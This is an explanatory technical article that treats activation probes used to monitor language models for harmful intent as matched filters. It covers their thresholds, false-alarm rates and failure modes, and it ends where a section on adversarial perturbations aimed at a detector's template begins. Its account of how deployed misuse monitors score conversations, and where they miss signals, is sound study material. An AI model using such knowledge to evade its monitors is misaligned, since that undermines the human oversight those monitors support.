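# Feature detectors as matched filters: adversarial examples, false alarms and monitors of harmful intent

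## Matched filters, false alarms and monitors that read activations

A matched filter detects a signal whose shape is known in advance. It multiplies the incoming data, number by number, by a stored copy of the signal, called the template, then adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Engineers developed the method in the 1940s, and it is still standard in radar, sonar and digital communications.

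Developers now use much the same arithmetic to screen conversations with large language models. Such a model computes long lists of numbers as it processes text. A developer can fit another list, called a linear probe, whose dot product with one of the model's lists is high when a user is asking for help with, for example, a cyberattack. Probes need so little computation that they can run on every word. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has put misuse probes into user-facing versions of its Gemini model. Anthropic has built a linear probe into the system that guards its Claude Sonnet 4.5.

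If a monitor of harmful intent is a template matcher, we can ask what triggers it falsely and what it misses. Radar engineers have long asked the same about their own detectors, and for some cases they have exact answers, which start from a short piece of algebra.

### The best template for a known signal

Several researchers arrived at the matched filter independently. D. O. North formulated it in terms of linear system theory in 1943, according to IEEE's *Matched filters*. He asked how small a pulse could be and still stand out from background noise. A journal printed his analysis twenty years later as *An Analysis of the factors which determine signal/noise discrimination in pulsed-carrier systems* (1963). Much of the early work was secret, and G. L. Turin's 1960 tutorial made it widely known. Turin (1983) wrote in *This Week's Citation Classic* that little in the tutorial was original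 with him and that it brought many people's work into the open literature.

Let x be a vector of data with one entry per measurement. Most of the time x contains only background noise n, which has mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each entry, and the rest of the matrix holds the covariances, which describe how the entries vary together. When the target is present, x = s + n, where s is the known signal. A linear detector computes the score w·x, where w is a vector of weights.

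The target shifts this score by w·s. Background noise alone makes the score wander with a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣw). Dividing the shift by the standard deviation gives the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

SNR = w·s / √(wᵀΣw)

An SNR of 4 therefore means a target raises the score by four standard deviations of the background. Many engineering texts define SNR as the square of this quantity, so the same detector would have an SNR of 16, or about 12 decibels.

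The simplest background is white noise, in which all entries have the same variance σ² and no two are correlated. The standard deviation of the score is then σ times the length of w, and the SNR reduces to |s| cos θ / σ, where θ is the angle between w and s. The length of w doesn't affect the SNR because it scales signal and noise equally. The SNR is highest at θ = 0, so the best template is a copy of the signal, w = s, which gives an SNR of |s|/σ. The signal's shape therefore has no effect on how well a detector can find it. IEEE gives the example of a long, weak pulse and a short, strong one, which are equally detectable if they carry the same energy. A faint pattern spread over thousands of numbers can be as easy to detect as a large jump in one of them, provided the template has the whole pattern.

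Real backgrounds are seldom white. For the general case, Girod (2013), in *Template Matching*, uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which states that the inner product of two vectors is never greater than the product of their lengths. The trick is to split the numerator of the SNR so that the noise covariance appears in both halves:

w·s = (Σ^½ w)·(Σ^−½ s) ≤ |Σ^½ w| |Σ^−½ s| = √(wᵀΣw) √(sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

Dividing both sides by √(wᵀΣw) leaves the SNR on the left and a ceiling on the right that no longer contains w. No linear detector can have an SNR above √(sᵀΣ⁻¹s). The two sides are equal only when Σ^½ w points the same way as Σ^−½ s, and solving for w gives the matched filter:

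w = Σ⁻¹s

Any positive multiple of this vector works equally well.

Wu, in *Signal Detection*, factors Σ⁻¹ as DᵀD and applies D to both the data and the signal. This step is called whitening because the transformed background Dn is white, meaning that it varies equally in all directions and its entries are uncorrelated. The problem is then reduced to the easier case of a white background, where the best detector takes the ordinary inner product of the whitened data and the whitened signal.

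An example with two numbers shows how whitening improves detection. Suppose that each number has a background variance of 1, that their correlation is 0.8, and that the target adds 2.4 to the first number and leaves the second unchanged. A detector that uses the signal itself as its template uses only the first number and has an SNR of 2.4. The matched filter is proportional to (1, −0.8), so it subtracts 0.8 times the second number from the first. The second number carries no signal, but it helps predict the noise in the first, so subtracting it cancels some of that noise. The target still shifts the score by 2.4, but the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6, and the SNR rises to 4.

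As this example shows, a detector may give a large weight to a quantity unrelated to the target, only to cancel background. Reading meaning into the weights can therefore be misleading. If the background changes so that the two numbers stop moving together, the subtraction adds noise instead of removing it. With uncorrelated numbers of variance 1, the same template's output has a standard deviation of 1.28 and an SNR of 1.9, worse than the naive template's 2.4.

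With whitening, the signal's direction also matters, and signals are easiest to detect in the directions where the background varies least. In the same correlated background, a signal of length 2.4 that raises both numbers together has a best possible SNR of 1.8, because the background often raises both together too. If a signal of the same length raises one number and lowers the other by the same amount, the best possible SNR is 5.4.

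So far the argument has compared linear detectors only with each other. If the noise is Gaussian, a stronger result holds. Wu starts from the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data with the target present divided by the probability without it. A threshold on this ratio gives the highest detection rate that any test can reach at a fixed rate of false alarms. For Gaussian noise its logarithm works out to

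xᵀΣ⁻¹s − ½ sᵀΣ⁻¹s

The second term is a constant, and the first is the matched filter's score. Under these assumptions, no detector, linear or not, can do better. If the noise isn't Gaussian, the filter still has the highest SNR of any linear detector, but Oppenheim and Verghese (2010) note in *Signal Detection* that it does not necessarily make the fewest errors. SNR depends only on an average shift and a variance, whereas false alarms come from the far tail of the background scores, where two distributions with the same variance can differ greatly.

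The score also grows with the size of the input, so a large input that fits the template poorly can outscore a small one that fits it well. In photographs, Girod subtracts the average brightness before matching because bright areas would otherwise score too high. He also counts every other object in the picture as noise, or "clutter". For language models, clutter is a better comparison than random noise, because the background of a harm monitor consists of all the harmless things people write about, some of which resemble the target far more than random noise would.

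### Thresholds, false alarms and detections

A detector flags an input when its score exceeds a chosen threshold. The false-alarm rate, which machine-learning papers call the false positive rate, is the share of non-target inputs that score above the threshold. The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of targets that do. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so reducing false alarms without missing more targets requires a higher SNR.

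For Gaussian scores Wu gives the exact relation between the two:

detection rate = Q( Q⁻¹(false-alarm rate) − SNR )

Here Q(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z, and Q⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose a detector has an SNR of 4. Measured in standard deviations, its background scores centre on 0 and its target scores centre on 4, both with a spread of 1. One background score in a hundred exceeds 2.33, so a threshold there gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detector misses a target only if noise lowers its score by more than 1.67 standard deviations. This happens to about 5% of targets, so the detector finds about 95% of them.

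The same threshold produces about 100 false alarms on 10,000 harmless inputs. Whether that is tolerable depends on how rare targets are. In the correlated example above, the naive template, with an SNR of 2.4, would catch only 53% of targets at the same false-alarm rate.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually use the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. If target and non-target scores follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, the SNR alone determines the AUROC.

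| SNR | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 99.6% |

A detector with an SNR of 2 has an AUROC above 0.9 but misses most of its targets once the threshold is strict, because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, including lax ones that no operator would use. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tests probes that look for conversations in which a mistake could do the user significant harm. Their mean AUROC was above 0.91 on realistic datasets unlike the synthetic ones used to fit them. If the scores were Gaussian with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.91 would correspond to an SNR of 1.9 and a detection rate of about a third at 1% false alarms. This conversion is rough because actual scores may have quite different tails, but it fits the paper's recommendation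 to use probes as a first line of defence and pass what they flag to a check that uses more compute.

### Activations, features, probes and adversarial examples

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called the activation, which often has thousands of entries. The activation depends on the earlier text as well as the token, so the same word has different activations in a chemistry lesson and in a threat.

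A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the language of a text or the presence of an edge in an image. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space, and the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. On this view, the feature corresponds to the known signal s. Stanković and Mandic (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Demystified*, similarly treat the small sliding windows of weights in image networks as matched filters.

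A linear probe consists of a weight vector w and a threshold. To fit one, a researcher collects activations from labeled texts, for instance "harmful" or "harmless", and adjusts the weights until the inner product w·x, where x is the activation vector, separates the two groups. Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, converts this score into a probability between 0 and 1. The conversion preserves the order of the scores, so a threshold on the probability is also a threshold on w·x.

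The probe and the matched filter coincide when harmful and harmless activations are both Gaussian with the same covariance Σ. Let s be the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one. The log-likelihood ratio is then linear in the activation, with weights Σ⁻¹s, and logistic regression converges on those weights as the number of examples grows. The probe's builder doesn't have to specify a template or whiten the activations, because fitting does both implicitly. Real activations may not meet these conditions, and a probe fitted on a limited collection of examples will match whatever distinguished the two groups in that collection.

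An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The input is usually a photograph, and the changes to its pixels are too small for a person to notice. A detector that adds up thousands of products is in principle vulnerable to such changes, because thousands of tiny changes can all push the total in the same direction.

### How a probe flags a conversation

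A working monitor has to turn a stream of token scores into one decision. Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), is a good example because its first stage is a linear probe in the strict sense. It is designed to stop people from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

As Claude reads a request and writes its answer, the probe combines the activations from across layers at each token and computes their weighted sum plus a constant. This adds very little computation because the model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate language model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, would take about 8 billion.

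Scores for single tokens are erratic, and one high score could cause a harmless conversation to be flagged. During fitting, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the score over a sliding window of 16 tokens. If fifteen tokens score −3 and one scores +20, the average is about −1.6, which is still on the harmless side of zero. In deployment, they replace the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

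In white noise, a plain average over a window is the matched filter for a steady signal that lasts as long as the window. If the errors of 16 token scores were independent, averaging them would multiply the SNR by four. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so the true gain is smaller. The window's length is also part of the template, and it can be a poor match for the signal. Kramár and colleagues describe a basic linear probe that averages over the whole prompt. When a harmful request takes up 50 tokens of a 5,000-token document, it moves that average only a hundredth as far as it would if it filled the document. With independent errors, a window around the request alone would have ten times the SNR. Some of their designs use the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens instead, which keeps the rest of the document from diluting the signal but gives harmless text many more chances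 to produce one high score.

The last step compares the smoothed score with the threshold. In Anthropic's system, an exchange that scores above the threshold goes to a second classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that reads the text. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal, or about one in a hundred of those escalated. A first stage can use such a loose threshold only because its false alarms take some computing time but don't turn users away.

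Newer monitors keep this sequence but replace the linear score with a more flexible one. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Beam-501B-A23B, a language model from Reflection AI. The probe compresses the activations, applies a nonlinear function, and carries a running memory from token to token, so each score also reflects earlier messages. Only its final step is a plain weighted sum. For one harmful request plotted in the paper, the score starts near zero and climbs over 19 tokens as the purpose becomes clear. The alarm goes off at the first token above the threshold.

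Alfano and colleagues set that threshold so that the probe would flag at most 5% of benign conversations in a validation set. The probe then detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text. These percentages can't be put directly into the Gaussian formula, because the 5% is a share of whole conversations and the 93.1% is a share of single passages. Each conversation gives the probe many chances to raise a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate per passage could be well below 5%.

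## How far networks and probes work as templates

Matched-filter theory fits some neural networks and probes much better than others. A matched filter compares every input with the same stored template, and a few very simple networks do the same. In deeper networks, the template changes with the input. A linear probe uses a fixed template, but applies it to a network's activations instead of raw data.

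### Networks with fixed and changing templates

In *Demystifying CNNs for Images by Matched Filters*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built a network consisting only of ten templates, one for each digit in MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Each template was the average of all the training images of its digit. The network took the inner product of a new image with every template and chose the digit with the highest score. It was right 57% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. When Li and colleagues let training adjust the templates, accuracy rose to 90%.

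Most errors before training involved the digit 8, probably because its average image overlaps many other digits. A copy of the signal is the best template only in white noise, and the other nine digits do not resemble white noise. Training can lower the weight of strokes that several digits share, much as the matched filter in a correlated background subtracts what the background shares with the signal.

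Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, use templates much smaller than the image. Each layer slides its templates across the picture and computes an inner product at every position, so a feature produces the same response wherever it appears. Stanković and Mandic compare this to a receiver that decides which of several known waveforms has arrived by picking the filter with the largest output. They assume all the waveforms have the same energy. Otherwise a strong template can outscore a weaker one that fits better, and the likelihood calculation corrects for this by subtracting half of each template's energy from its score. The classical detector therefore also adds a constant to each score, which machine-learning researchers call a bias.

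The comparison is less obvious beyond the first layer, because later layers receive inner products that have passed through a nonlinear function. The most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, worked out what the whole stack computes. Each ReLU either passes its number on unchanged or blocks it. Once the input has settled which units pass and which block, only multiplications and additions remain, and these collapse into a single step. The score for class c is

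score_c(x) = a_c(x)·x + b_c(x)

where a_c(x) is a template and b_c(x) a bias. Both depend on the input x.

A network with two inputs shows how the template can change with the input. Suppose its score is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − max(0, x₁ − x₂). For the input (2, 1), both maxima are positive and the score simplifies to 2x₂ − 1, so the template is (0, 2), the bias is −1 and the score is 1. For the input (1, 2), the second maximum is zero, so the template is (1, 1), the bias is still −1 and the score is 2. The template stays the same within a region of inputs and changes only where a unit switches on or off. A single layer of 100 ReLUs can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ such regions.

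The template is also the gradient of the score, which lists how fast the score changes as each pixel changes. Standard software computes it in one backward pass through the network. Researchers were already plotting these gradients, called saliency maps, to see which pixels a classification depended on. Balestriero and Baraniuk proved that for networks built from ReLUs and similar piecewise-linear parts, these maps describe the score exactly, apart from the bias. For networks with smoother functions, the maps are an approximation.

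When a network constructs its template from the input image, a good match is partly built in. We therefore learn less about the image than we would from a match with a template fixed in advance. Balestriero and Baraniuk show that in an idealised network with unlimited flexibility, the best template for the correct class of a training image is a scaled copy of that image, and the best template for each wrong class is a scaled negative of it. Their plots from real networks looked partly like this. Given a photograph of an airplane, the templates resembled an airplane or its negative, and larger networks came closer to the idealised pattern. The matched filter's arithmetic still carries over fully within one region, where a small change to the input changes the score by exactly the inner product of that change with the template.

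The formula doesn't show how much of the decision depends on the template and how much on the bias. To find out, Balestriero and Baraniuk trained the same convolutional network in four ways, with or without trainable biases and with or without batch normalisation, which subtracts an average from a layer's outputs and rescales them. They classified the test images once with the full score and once with the inner product alone. The second dataset, CIFAR-10, contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

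| Trained with | MNIST, full score | MNIST, template only | CIFAR-10, full score | CIFAR-10, template only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 99.4% | 99.4% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Biases | 99.4% | 99.4% | 78.5% | 66.5% |
| Batch normalisation | 67.9% | 67.9% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Both | 99.5% | 81.9% | 80.6% | 34.6% |

Templates alone can make a good classifier. The network without biases or batch normalisation came within 5 percentage points of the best result on CIFAR-10 and matched the best result on MNIST almost exactly. It did far better than the 90% that Li and colleagues got from ten fixed templates, which roughly indicates how much a network gains when its templates can change.

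The network with both additions was the most accurate on CIFAR-10, but it lost more than half of its accuracy without its bias. Removing the bias is a harsh test, since this network was not trained to classify images from its templates alone. Still, the result shows that an ordinary network cannot be treated as purely a bank of matched filters. Its bias carries information about the image because it varies from image to image, whereas the classical detector uses one constant bias per class.

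Language models are further from the simple case because they contain smooth functions that are not piecewise linear, so their ordinary gradient does not reproduce their output. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) gets around this for versions of the open models Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The method computes the gradient while holding some factors fixed at the values they take for a given text. Multiplying the input by the resulting matrix reproduces the model's output vector with an error of about one part in a million. Each matrix is valid for only one text, so the method provides a template for every input but does not show that the model has a manageable set of them.

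### Probes as matched filters

A linear probe uses the same weights for every activation, no matter how complicated the computation that produced it, so matched-filter theory applies directly to the probe.

The simplest probe uses the difference of means, the difference between the two groups' average activations, as its weights. This is the matched filter for white noise. Fisher's linear discriminant, a method from 1936, multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance, which gives the matched filter for correlated noise. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes that the two coincide if the activations vary equally in all directions. Similarly, *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (2026) proves that a probe fitted by least squares on whitened data with balanced classes points along the difference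 of means.

On real activations, the difference of means and the probe can be far apart, and they have different uses. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the difference of means a "pattern", because it is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes, and calls the probe a "filter", because it is the direction from which the concept is easiest to read. In the earlier example with two correlated numbers, the pattern was (1, 0) and the filter was (1, −0.8). The pattern is better for specifying a concept, for instance to remove it from the activations. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, the paper's results improved steadily as the direction moved from filter to pattern. The filter is better for detection, as long as the correlations in the background activations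 stay the same.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested this account of probes on language models. They start from the standard formula for balanced classes with Gaussian scores:

AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2)

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The √2 appears because the AUROC compares two random scores, and their difference has twice the variance of a single score. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) derives the same formula for probes of social bias, with the same best template Σ⁻¹s.

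Now suppose that we fit a probe w on one dataset and use it on another, for which the ideal template would be Σ⁻¹s. The SNR on the second dataset depends on the angle between the two templates, measured in a way that takes account of the noise:

SNR = (best possible SNR) × cos θ, where cos θ = wᵀΣ(Σ⁻¹s) / ( √(wᵀΣw) √(sᵀΣ⁻¹s) )

The mismatch angle θ is the angle, after whitening, between the signal that arrives and the signal for which the template is ideal. An ordinary cosine between the two weight vectors can be a badly misleading measure of this mismatch, because it counts every direction equally, including those in which the activations hardly vary and a difference in weights has almost no effect on the scores.

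Ying and colleagues fitted logistic-regression probes on 24 datasets about truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, using three open models from 2024 (Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B). For each pair of datasets in the same domain, they measured how well a probe from one worked on the other and compared the AUROC with the ordinary and covariance-weighted cosines. A straight line through the covariance-weighted cosines explained at least 93% of the variation in AUROC (R² ≥ 0.93) in all eight combinations of model, layer and domain. With ordinary cosines, the figure ranged from 6% to 72%. When they kept each entry's variance but ignored the correlations between entries, R² on the general language tasks fell from 0.936 to 0.002.

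The relation between the cosine and AUROC is close to a straight line because their method weights the cosine by the total covariance, which includes the difference between the classes as well as the variation within them. For a task that the ideal probe separates very well, the cosine is then SNR/√(4 + SNR²). SNRs of 1, 2 and 3 give cosines of 0.45, 0.71 and 0.83, and AUROCs of 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98. Both quantities flatten out at a similar rate, so the plot of one against the other is nearly straight. If the cosine is weighted by only the variation within classes, the relation is curved, and the R² of a straight-line fit to their main data falls from 0.98 to 0.83.

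These results also support treating logistic regression as an estimate of Fisher's discriminant. Replacing the logistic probe for the new dataset with Fisher's direction changed R² by less than 0.05, whereas replacing it with the difference of means lowered R² to 0.79. The method is of limited use for forecasting, because computing the cosine requires labeled examples from the new dataset, and anyone who has those can measure the AUROC directly. It is more useful for explaining why many probes fail on new data. A failing probe's template points away from the new matched filter in the directions where the activations vary.

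### The cost of estimating the background

The matched filter's weights depend on a covariance matrix, which in practice has to be estimated from data. For an activation with 4,000 entries, the matrix contains about 8 million different variances and covariances, and inverting an inaccurate estimate of it can make the filter worse rather than better.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured how much this matters for probes that detect hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements by a language model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B factual and hallucinated answers from three existing datasets and fitted several kinds of probe to the activations at the last token. The mean AUROCs over the nine combinations of model and dataset were:

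| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 |
| Fisher's discriminant with a shrunken covariance | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| The same penalised regression after full whitening | 0.790 |

Taking account of the covariance helps, since every method that does so in moderation beats the plain difference of means. Fully whitening the activations before fitting gives the worst result, because some directions appear less noisy in a limited sample than they really are, and whitening magnifies them. The second method avoids this by blending the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix, which moves the template part of the way back towards the difference of means. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect.

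Radar engineers face a simpler version of the same problem when they use several antennas. They know what signal to look for but must estimate the covariance of the background from other measurements. In the 1970s, Reed, Mallett and Brennan calculated that a filter estimated from K independent Gaussian samples of pure background in N dimensions loses on average a fraction (N − 1)/(K + 1) of the squared SNR. *Multichannel adaptive signal detection* (2021) gives the resulting rule that keeping the loss to 3 decibels, or half the squared SNR, requires at least 2N − 3 samples. *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Beamforming Under Finite Training* (2026) describes this as the origin of the common advice to collect about two samples per sensor.

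A loss of 3 decibels multiplies the SNR, as defined here, by about 0.71. A detector that would have had an SNR of 4 has one of 2.8 instead, and its detection rate at 1% false alarms falls from 95% to about 69%. *A short overview of adaptive multichannel filters SNR loss analysis* (2021) shows that the SNR collapses as the number of samples falls toward the number of dimensions. With fewer samples than dimensions, the estimated covariance has no inverse.

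Lee and colleagues' activations had about 4,000 entries, so the rule calls for about 8,000 examples. They trained each probe on four fifths of a dataset, or about 3,300 examples for TruthfulQA, 4,700 for FaithDial and 16,000 for HaluEval, which means only HaluEval had enough. On FaithDial, a plain Fisher discriminant would keep less than 40% of the ideal SNR on average, and on TruthfulQA it couldn't be computed without an extra assumption. Probes probably need more examples than the radar rule suggests, because a radar's signal is known in advance, while a probe's builder has to estimate the signal as well as the noise.

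A related problem appears in the results of Ying and colleagues, where the best possible SNR computed from the fitting data averaged more than 100 in every combination. Most of that SNR is almost certainly overfitting, because the activations of Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 entries and none of the fitting sets for it had that many examples. A real SNR of that size would mean that the probes essentially never make a mistake. Hai and Li remove this inflation by choosing the direction on one set of data and estimating the separation on another. They get values of about 8 to 40 for texts that state a person's gender or other group outright.

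Collecting more examples does not always solve the problem. *Multichannel adaptive signal detection* gives the example of an airborne radar with 30 antennas and 40 pulses, hence 1,200 dimensions. With a bandwidth of 10 MHz, it would need background samples from a stretch of about 36 kilometres, over which the terrain may change completely. Engineers therefore reduce the number of dimensions or assume that the covariance has a simple structure, such as equal noise in all directions plus a few strong sources of interference. A monitor's developer can gather millions of harmless conversations more easily than radar engineers can find enough uniform ground, but the conversations also have to resemble the traffic that the monitor will be used on.

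Lee and colleagues make a stronger claim in their paper's title, that hallucination appears in the activations as a shift of the mean. When they removed the direction of the mean difference, logistic regression fell to an AUROC of 0.499, no better than guessing. This is bound to happen with a linear probe, because its average score can't differ between two groups with the same average activation. A small neural network that they trained in place of the logistic regression provides better evidence. It could have exploited differences of any shape, yet its AUROC differed from the regression's by at most 0.002. The claim holds for prepared pairs of answers, but in a small test on text that a model had generated itself, the same direction was useless, with an AUROC of 0.477.

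### A test with a known signal

In all these experiments, researchers have to infer the signal from labeled examples. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) added the signal themselves. They used activation steering, a common technique that adds a vector to a language model's activations to change its behavior, and asked whether a model could learn to report that it had been steered.

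Their theory treats the added vector v as a known signal of strength α. If the activations that a prompt would normally produce vary around a mean μ with covariance Σ, the best detector computes the matched filter's score

vᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

and its SNR is α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). This leads to two predictions. Detection should improve sharply once α is large enough, and it should depend on the direction of the added vector, so that a vector of the same length pointing elsewhere goes unnoticed.

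To make a vector for a concept such as "London", they took the activation for a prompt about it and subtracted the average for 152 ordinary words such as "table" and "lamp". They added the vector about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. They then used 500 concepts to train seven open models to answer in words whether a vector was present and which concept it stood for. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the additions and named the right concept in 71.2% of cases. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. No model raised a false alarm when nothing had been added. Before training, no model detected more than 8.1% of the additions.

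Detection rises with strength, as expected, but somewhat more steeply than a matched filter predicts. For Gemma 2 9B, it went from 0% at α = 0.5 to 56% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2. Fitting the Gaussian formula for a single matched filter to the last two figures gives 29% detection at α = 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of about 10%, but Fonseca Rivera and Africa observed neither. Differences in length between the concept vectors can't explain the steeper curve, because they would make it flatter. The model seems to suppress weak signals more strongly than a plain weighted sum would.

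The agreement is better for direction. Fonseca Rivera and Africa built vectors for the same concepts by other methods and scaled them to the same length. Each method's detection rate correlated strongly (r above 0.9) with the cosine between its vectors and the kind used in training.

| How the vector was made | Cosine with training direction | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median difference | 0.94 | 96% |
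| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Fisher's discriminant | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The models learned to detect particular directions, not just any disturbance. The random direction is weak evidence for this, because one eighth of the detection training examples contained random vectors of the same length, which the models were trained to ignore. The principal component is more convincing, because the models had no training on vectors of that kind and still detected almost none of them.

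Their templates seem more likely to be unwhitened, though the evidence isn't decisive. Among vectors of a given length, a detector with weights Σ⁻¹v responds most strongly to one that points along Σ⁻¹v, which is Fisher's direction. A whitened matched filter should therefore detect the Fisher vectors even better than the training vectors, but only 9% of the Fisher vectors were detected, against 89% of the training vectors. However, the small set of ordinary words can't provide an accurate covariance in thousands of dimensions, so the supposed Fisher vectors may have pointed largely at random.

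Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that in Gemma 2 9B, the layers after the addition gradually turn the different concept vectors towards one shared direction. The average cosine with that direction rises from about 0.2 where the vector is added to about 0.75 at the final layer. A single linear map plus a constant predicts most of this change. When the researchers skipped the layers in between and added the predicted vector directly at the end, the model reported an addition with probability 0.503, almost the same as the 0.502 after a normal addition. Adding the original vector at the end gave only 0.326. The model therefore seems to need only one template for detection, because its earlier layers rotate many different signals to match it.

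### Where fixed templates fall short

Balestriero and Baraniuk call the assumption of Gaussian noise overly simplistic for images, where most of the variation comes from changes in position, lighting and background. In their experiments, a penalty that pushed the templates of different classes towards being at right angles to each other improved accuracy, which suggests that templates matched to white noise were not the best available.

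The evidence that activations are Gaussian is mixed. Ying and colleagues found that most probe scores were roughly Gaussian, with 73% of the skewness values within ±0.5. Lee and colleagues' statistical tests rejected a Gaussian distribution for both classes in all nine of their combinations, but the Gaussian formula still fits their data well. Along the difference of means, they report SNRs between 1.2 and 1.6, for which the formula gives AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.87, the same range they measured. This agreement supports using the formula for typical scores, but it is weak evidence about the rare, extreme scores that cause false alarms at a strict threshold.

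Many labeled examples may also contain no signal. Hai and Li show that probes of social bias reach AUROCs near 1 on test sentences that all mention the person's group. If only 30% of the sentences mention it, then by their formula no classifier, linear or not, can exceed an AUROC of about 0.755, however far apart the two groups are in the activations. A monitor of harmful intent can face a similar limit if the label describes a whole conversation and most of its passages are innocuous.

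A bank of fixed templates is also limited in the shape of the region it can treat as noise. *Generalized Approach to Matched Filtering using Neural Networks* (Yan, Avagyan and colleagues, 2021) studied this limit for gravitational-wave detectors, which search for collisions of black holes. The signal's shape depends on the black holes' masses and spins, so astronomers use many templates and raise an alarm if any template's score exceeds the threshold. An input counts as noise only if every score is below the threshold. If two inputs both count as noise, so does their average, because each template's score on the average is the average of its two scores. The inputs that count as noise therefore form a convex region, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Adding templates can shrink the region but can't give it a hollow or split it in two.

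In Gaussian noise, the best possible region is convex as well, but a bank of templates can still get its outline wrong. Yan and colleagues give an example with two possible signals, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The bank scores each input only by its better match, so (2, 2) and (2, −5) get the same score. The optimal test adds up the evidence for both signals. If the signals are equally common and the noise has variance 1, the first input is about twice as strong evidence of a signal as the second. The bank already contains every possible signal, so the error doesn't come from a lack of templates.

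With other kinds of noise, the best region often isn't convex. Suppose a single measurement has a target value of 2 and Cauchy noise, which produces extreme values much more often than Gaussian noise. A measurement of 3 is 5 times as likely with the target present as without it, while a measurement of 10 is only about 1.6 times as likely, because such outliers are common either way. A test that requires a ratio of at least 3 flags measurements between about 1.6 and 4.4 and treats values outside that range as noise. No threshold on a template's score can do this, because any threshold that flags 3 also flags 10.

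Yan and colleagues start from a bank of matched filters and make it more flexible. They write the choice of the highest score as a stack of ReLUs, using the identity max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b). The resulting network initially makes the same decisions as the bank, and training on recorded noise with simulated signals can then change its decision boundary into any shape. On data from the LIGO observatory, the trained networks outperformed matched filtering at false-alarm rates above 0.005%. Because such a network has several layers, its templates depend on the input, as Balestriero and Baraniuk describe.

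A linear probe's limit applies to the activations, not the text. The probe divides activation space with a flat boundary, but the layers below it may have bent the space so much that the texts on the harmless side have no simple relation to one another. If those layers have separated the two classes well, a flat boundary loses very little, and the tiny difference between Lee and colleagues' linear and nonlinear probes is consistent with this. Hai and Li show that a flat boundary could lose more if the activations lie on a curved surface such as a sphere. A linear probe then measures the straight-line distance between the two classes, which cannot exceed the sphere's diameter, whereas a nonlinear probe could follow the surface. Reflection AI's nonlinear monitor for cyber misuse is not limited to a flat boundary or to straight-line distances.

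## Adversarial examples as inputs aligned with a template

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks misclassify slightly altered photographs because many tiny changes, all aligned with a template, add up to a large change in the score. Later researchers accepted the arithmetic but disputed how much it explains. Much of their disagreement is about why networks learn templates that are so easy to exploit.

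### The worst small change to an input

Suppose a detector computes the score w·x and an attacker adds a small change δ to the input. The score moves by w·δ, whatever x is. The largest move the attacker can cause depends on what counts as a small change.

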